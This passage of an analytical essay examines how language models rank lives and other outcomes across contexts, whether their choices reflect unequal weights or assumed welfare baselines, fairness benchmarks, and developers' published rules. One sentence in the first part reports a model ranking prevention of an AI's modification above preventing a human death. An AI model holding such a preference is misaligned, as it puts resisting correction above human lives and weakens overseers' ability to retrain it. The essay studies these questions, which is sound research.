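In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such results hold when a model is doing a particular job. They gave similar choices to Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog. The models could reason briefly before choosing. The 50 outcomes included preventing one death, or adding one year of life, in each of seven regions.

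The broad order of outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation between rankings of 0.96, where 1 means the same order. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. This multiple ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

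The 2.47 figure covers every kind of pair, including animals and sums of money, so it isn't an estimate for lives alone. It also depends on the baseline, because a ratio of utilities needs a zero point, and Trhlik and colleagues set zero at "no change". An outcome with a utility barely above zero can therefore produce a very large ratio, which may explain why 5% of pairs shifted by a factor of 38 or more. The study doesn't re-estimate GPT-4o's ten-to-one rate for newer models, because its ratios compare single outcomes rather than measure how many lives in one country a model would trade for one in another.

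How consistently the models ranked life-saving outcomes across contexts varied by model. In Qwen3-30B, the rankings in the two least similar contexts had a correlation of only 0.42. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lowest correlation was 0.96, though a model could achieve much of that by always ranking preventing a death above preventing the loss of a year of life. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranking of lives relative to other outcomes did change with context. For six of the seven regions, it ranked preventing an AI from being modified above preventing a death there when the context was a school essay, but it did so for none of them in the bare question, the news article or the Reddit post.

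The bare question also tilts models' answers. In a separate experiment, Trhlik and colleagues asked the five models to compare 15 countries on questions such as which has cooler people. All five leaned further towards rich countries in the bare question than on average across contexts, and further towards poorer countries in the video blog. On Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context shifted answers significantly in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the question did so in 10%. Operators who want to know how a model will treat District B should therefore test it on outage schedules.

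### Unequal weights or different assumptions?

A model's choice between two people can reflect how much weight it gives each of them, but also how much good it assumes the outcome does them:

weight × assumed change in welfare.

The tests show only the combined effect of how much weight a model gives each person and how much it assumes that person would benefit. If a question gives only the person's country, such as Pakistan or the United States, the model has to fill in their age, income and dependants, and whether anyone else would have saved them. Suppose a model gives everyone equal weight but assumes that nine out of ten of the Americans would have been treated anyway, while the Pakistani would have died. On a counterfactual baseline, it will treat saving ten Americans as equal to saving one Pakistani, because each choice adds one survivor. A model that gives priority to people who are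 worse off would also lean towards saving the Pakistani. Both models would reverse the ranking produced by the value of a statistical life, which is usually higher in richer countries.

Some evidence fits this explanation. Trhlik and colleagues report that Kerche and colleagues audited GPT-4o-mini with 20.3 million comparisons between places and found that it favoured rich, Western ones. If GPT-4o has the same tendency, it rates rich countries highly as places but ranks American lives below Pakistani ones. That combination makes sense if the model treats people in poorer countries as needing more help. But need can't explain the gap between Japan and the United States. Both are rich countries with advanced hospitals, and a Japanese patient doesn't have ten times as many years left as an American one. Unequal weights or a guess about which answer the questioner wants are likelier explanations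 for that gap. Trhlik and colleagues also leave open whether context changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects.

The difference matters for anyone trying to correct the model. Mazeika and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. If a model values people unequally, this retraining could be a good remedy. If the model is right that some people need more help, the same retraining could remove a true belief. The simulated citizens were also based on US census data, so simulated Americans would be deciding how much weight to give harms to Pakistanis.

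### Varying only what people expect

A better test would state the facts that a model otherwise has to guess, hold the change in welfare fixed, and vary only what people expect. Suppose a model must take 4 hours of power a day from one of two districts. The prompt says that they have the same population, incomes and appliances, and that without the cut each would keep its present supply. Three versions would separate the main possibilities:

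| What differs | District A | District B | Expectation baseline | 12-hour standard | Counterfactual baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations | gets 12, expects 12 | gets 12, expects 8 | Cut B | Tie | Tie |
| Supply | gets 20, expects 8 | gets 12, expects 8 | Tie | Cut A | Tie |
| Country only | gets 12, expects 12 | gets 12, expects 12 | Tie | Tie | Tie |

In the first version, whichever district loses power drops from 12 hours to 8, so a model that consistently cuts power to B is using B's low expectations as a reason to do so. In the last version, the options tie under every baseline, so a model that still favours one country either gives its people more weight or relies on an assumption that isn't in the prompt.

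Disappointment can itself hurt, so in the first version the prompt should specify that residents of both districts would be equally upset. Otherwise a model might spare A because it predicts that A's residents would suffer more, which would be a judgment about welfare rather than a choice of baseline. In the second version, a model might cut A's power because it rates the thirteenth hour below the twelfth, so the tester would need to specify what households do with each hour or try several levels of supply.

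The test should also let the model express no preference, and should pose the question in several contexts. To measure how much expectations count, the tester could shrink the cut to A until the model is indifferent between the two cuts. If the model judges taking 2 hours from A to be as bad as taking 4 from B, it gives losses below expectations twice the weight of other losses, which is about how people weigh losses against gains in their own lives. The tester could also give the model the participants' task from Charité and colleagues' experiment with the $5 and $15, and see whether it too redistributes less when the strangers already know their amounts.

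### Models that hand out work

Choosing between two sentences is a long way from running a rationing scheme. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, put 20 models in charge of a simulated community:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-chat, GPT-5-High, o3 and o4-mini
- **Anthropic:** Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1
- **Google:** Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash
- **DeepSeek:** V3-0324, V3.1 and R1
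- **Alibaba:** Qwen3-Max-preview and Qwen3-235B
- **Others:** Grok 4, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and Hunyuan-TurboS

Each model assigned maths problems and factual questions, one at a time, to 12 recipients, all smaller language models of varying ability. Shi and colleagues treated each task as a job, so a recipient's "welfare" was the number of tasks it received. They measured fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of those numbers, and efficiency as correct answers divided by the cost of producing them. A model's score was fairness times efficiency.

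| Who assigns the tasks | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: one of the most efficient recipients so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian preference, because they accept severe inequality for the sake of efficiency. Their results suggest that the inequality instead comes from relying too much on recipients' reputations. A planner that cared only about efficiency would follow the last rule, which scored 122 for efficiency, while the highest score for any model was 69. GPT-5-High was both less equal and less efficient than DeepSeek-V3-0324, so its extra inequality did not make it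 more efficient. Only five of the 20 models scored higher than random choice. Shi and colleagues also found that several leading chatbots relied too much on the recipients' initial ratings and too little on how they actually performed. The models could see only the three most recent rounds of history, which may have made this worse.

Small changes to the instructions altered the results. When Shi and colleagues allowed DeepSeek-V3 only one sentence of reasoning, its fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. They also added threats, rewards and moral appeals to the instructions of ten models. Threatening penalties for inequality raised fairness scores by 0.08 on average, and by 0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4, whose efficiency fell by about a quarter. Appeals to fairness as a norm or as a value in itself raised the scores by only 0.02 or 0.03. An operator could therefore change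 how unequally a model spreads outages by adding a line to its instructions that residents might never see.

The benchmark provides little evidence about how expectations affect the weighing of harms. Its recipients are programs, which have no welfare in the ordinary sense and can't be disappointed. The Gini coefficient compares how much each program has received, without accounting for how much it was used to receiving.

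### Dividing things fairly

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, compared models with people on ten problems from a 2007 study by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe. In each problem, someone has to divide a few indivisible goods, and sometimes money, among people who value the goods differently. Hosseini and Khanna gave each problem 100 times to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

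One of their examples shows how ideas of fairness can conflict. In it, Ann values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25 (names added).

| Ann gets | Ben gets | Ann's value | Ben's value | What this achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | First | 35 | 35 | Equality |
| First | Second | 45 | 40 | Neither prefers the other's share |
| First | Second and third | 45 | 65 | The most for whoever is worse off |
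| First and third | Second | 80 | 40 | The highest total |

The first two divisions involve throwing a good away. People in the 2007 study often chose the most equal division. The models rarely did unless it was also envy-free, meaning nobody would rather have someone else's share. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed envy-free divisions 51.1% of the time, compared with 43.8% for people. GPT-4o's choices were closest to people's overall, and it was the only model that used money to reduce inequality.

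A planner can check for envy by asking Ann and Ben what each thinks of both shares, but checking for equality requires comparing Ann's welfare with Ben's. So the people's choices relied more on interpersonal comparisons than the models' choices did. Any planner has to make such comparisons to decide which of two districts is worse off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may not have been avoiding them on principle, though. It tended to give each person their favourite item and discard whatever was left, which is an easy way to avoid envy.

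When Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a list of divisions to choose from, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the equal one. The models may have favoured equality all along but had trouble finding an equal division, or the list may have made equality more salient. Either way, a model can appear to have different values in a forced choice than in an open request, which is another reason to be cautious about exchange rates from forced choices. All four models also answered differently when they were one of the people receiving a share, whereas people's answers did not change significantly.

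### Developers' published rules

Developers could settle some of this by telling their models which baseline to use. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), a February statement on adapting ChatGPT to different countries, does not specify one. It allows language, tone and cultural references to vary and promises to respect local laws, but it requires the balance of facts to stay the same. If local law requires an omission, the model must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. Some limits apply everywhere, including bans on enabling violence, terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance.

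These fixed limits resemble an absolute standard because they apply even where people are used to persecution. But they restrict what the model may help with and don't define how well people should live. They would stop a model from helping to persecute District B's residents, but they don't determine whether 4 hours of electricity is too little.

OpenAI sets out its main rules for its models in the Model Spec. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, including harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Another value, care, includes considering the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social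 and professional norms.

Asking about an action's consequences suggests a counterfactual baseline, and considering people's circumstances would give some weight to need. Social norms could introduce an expectation baseline, as they did for the waiter and the missing tip. That is sensible for tips, but if a model did the same for electricity, it could treat years of outages as the norm and judge the next outage against it.

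Anthropic published its current rules for Claude in January 2026 and uses them in training, as Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, list eight things that affect how much weight Claude should give a potential harm:

- how likely it is
- what difference Claude's action makes
- how severe and reversible it is
- how many people it affects
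- whether Claude is its immediate cause
- whether anyone consented
- how responsible Claude is for it
- how vulnerable the people involved are

None of these is a welfare baseline, and several can't be applied without one. If a grid manager asked Claude to write a schedule that cuts power to District B, for instance, the severity of the harm would depend on the baseline. The second item on the list, whose example is a request for freely available information, concerns how much Claude adds to what the manager could do alone. That isn't a counterfactual baseline for B's welfare, because a small contribution from Claude doesn't make four hours without power any less bad for B. Consent doesn't provide a baseline either, and residents who rarely complain haven't agreed to anything.

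Vulnerability is the best reason on the list for sparing B, though Askell and Carlsmith's example is vulnerable people using consumer apps, not poor districts. Askell and Carlsmith also include equal and fair treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups among the values Claude should weigh. A model that followed the list conscientiously would probably hesitate to cut B, but an equally conscientious model could measure severity by B's expectations and write the schedule that cuts B.

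The omission may be deliberate, since Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. A single baseline would work badly because a broken pension promise and an untreated illness call for different comparisons. But Askell and Carlsmith also acknowledge that judgment is harder to predict and evaluate than rules. This is a serious drawback when the people who bear a loss can't see how the model measured it.

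Worked examples could guide a model's judgment without a general rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have answers that several considerations support, so a model can't learn from them what to do in hard cases. A harder example would compare two districts that differ only in what their residents expect, since the right answer depends entirely on the baseline.
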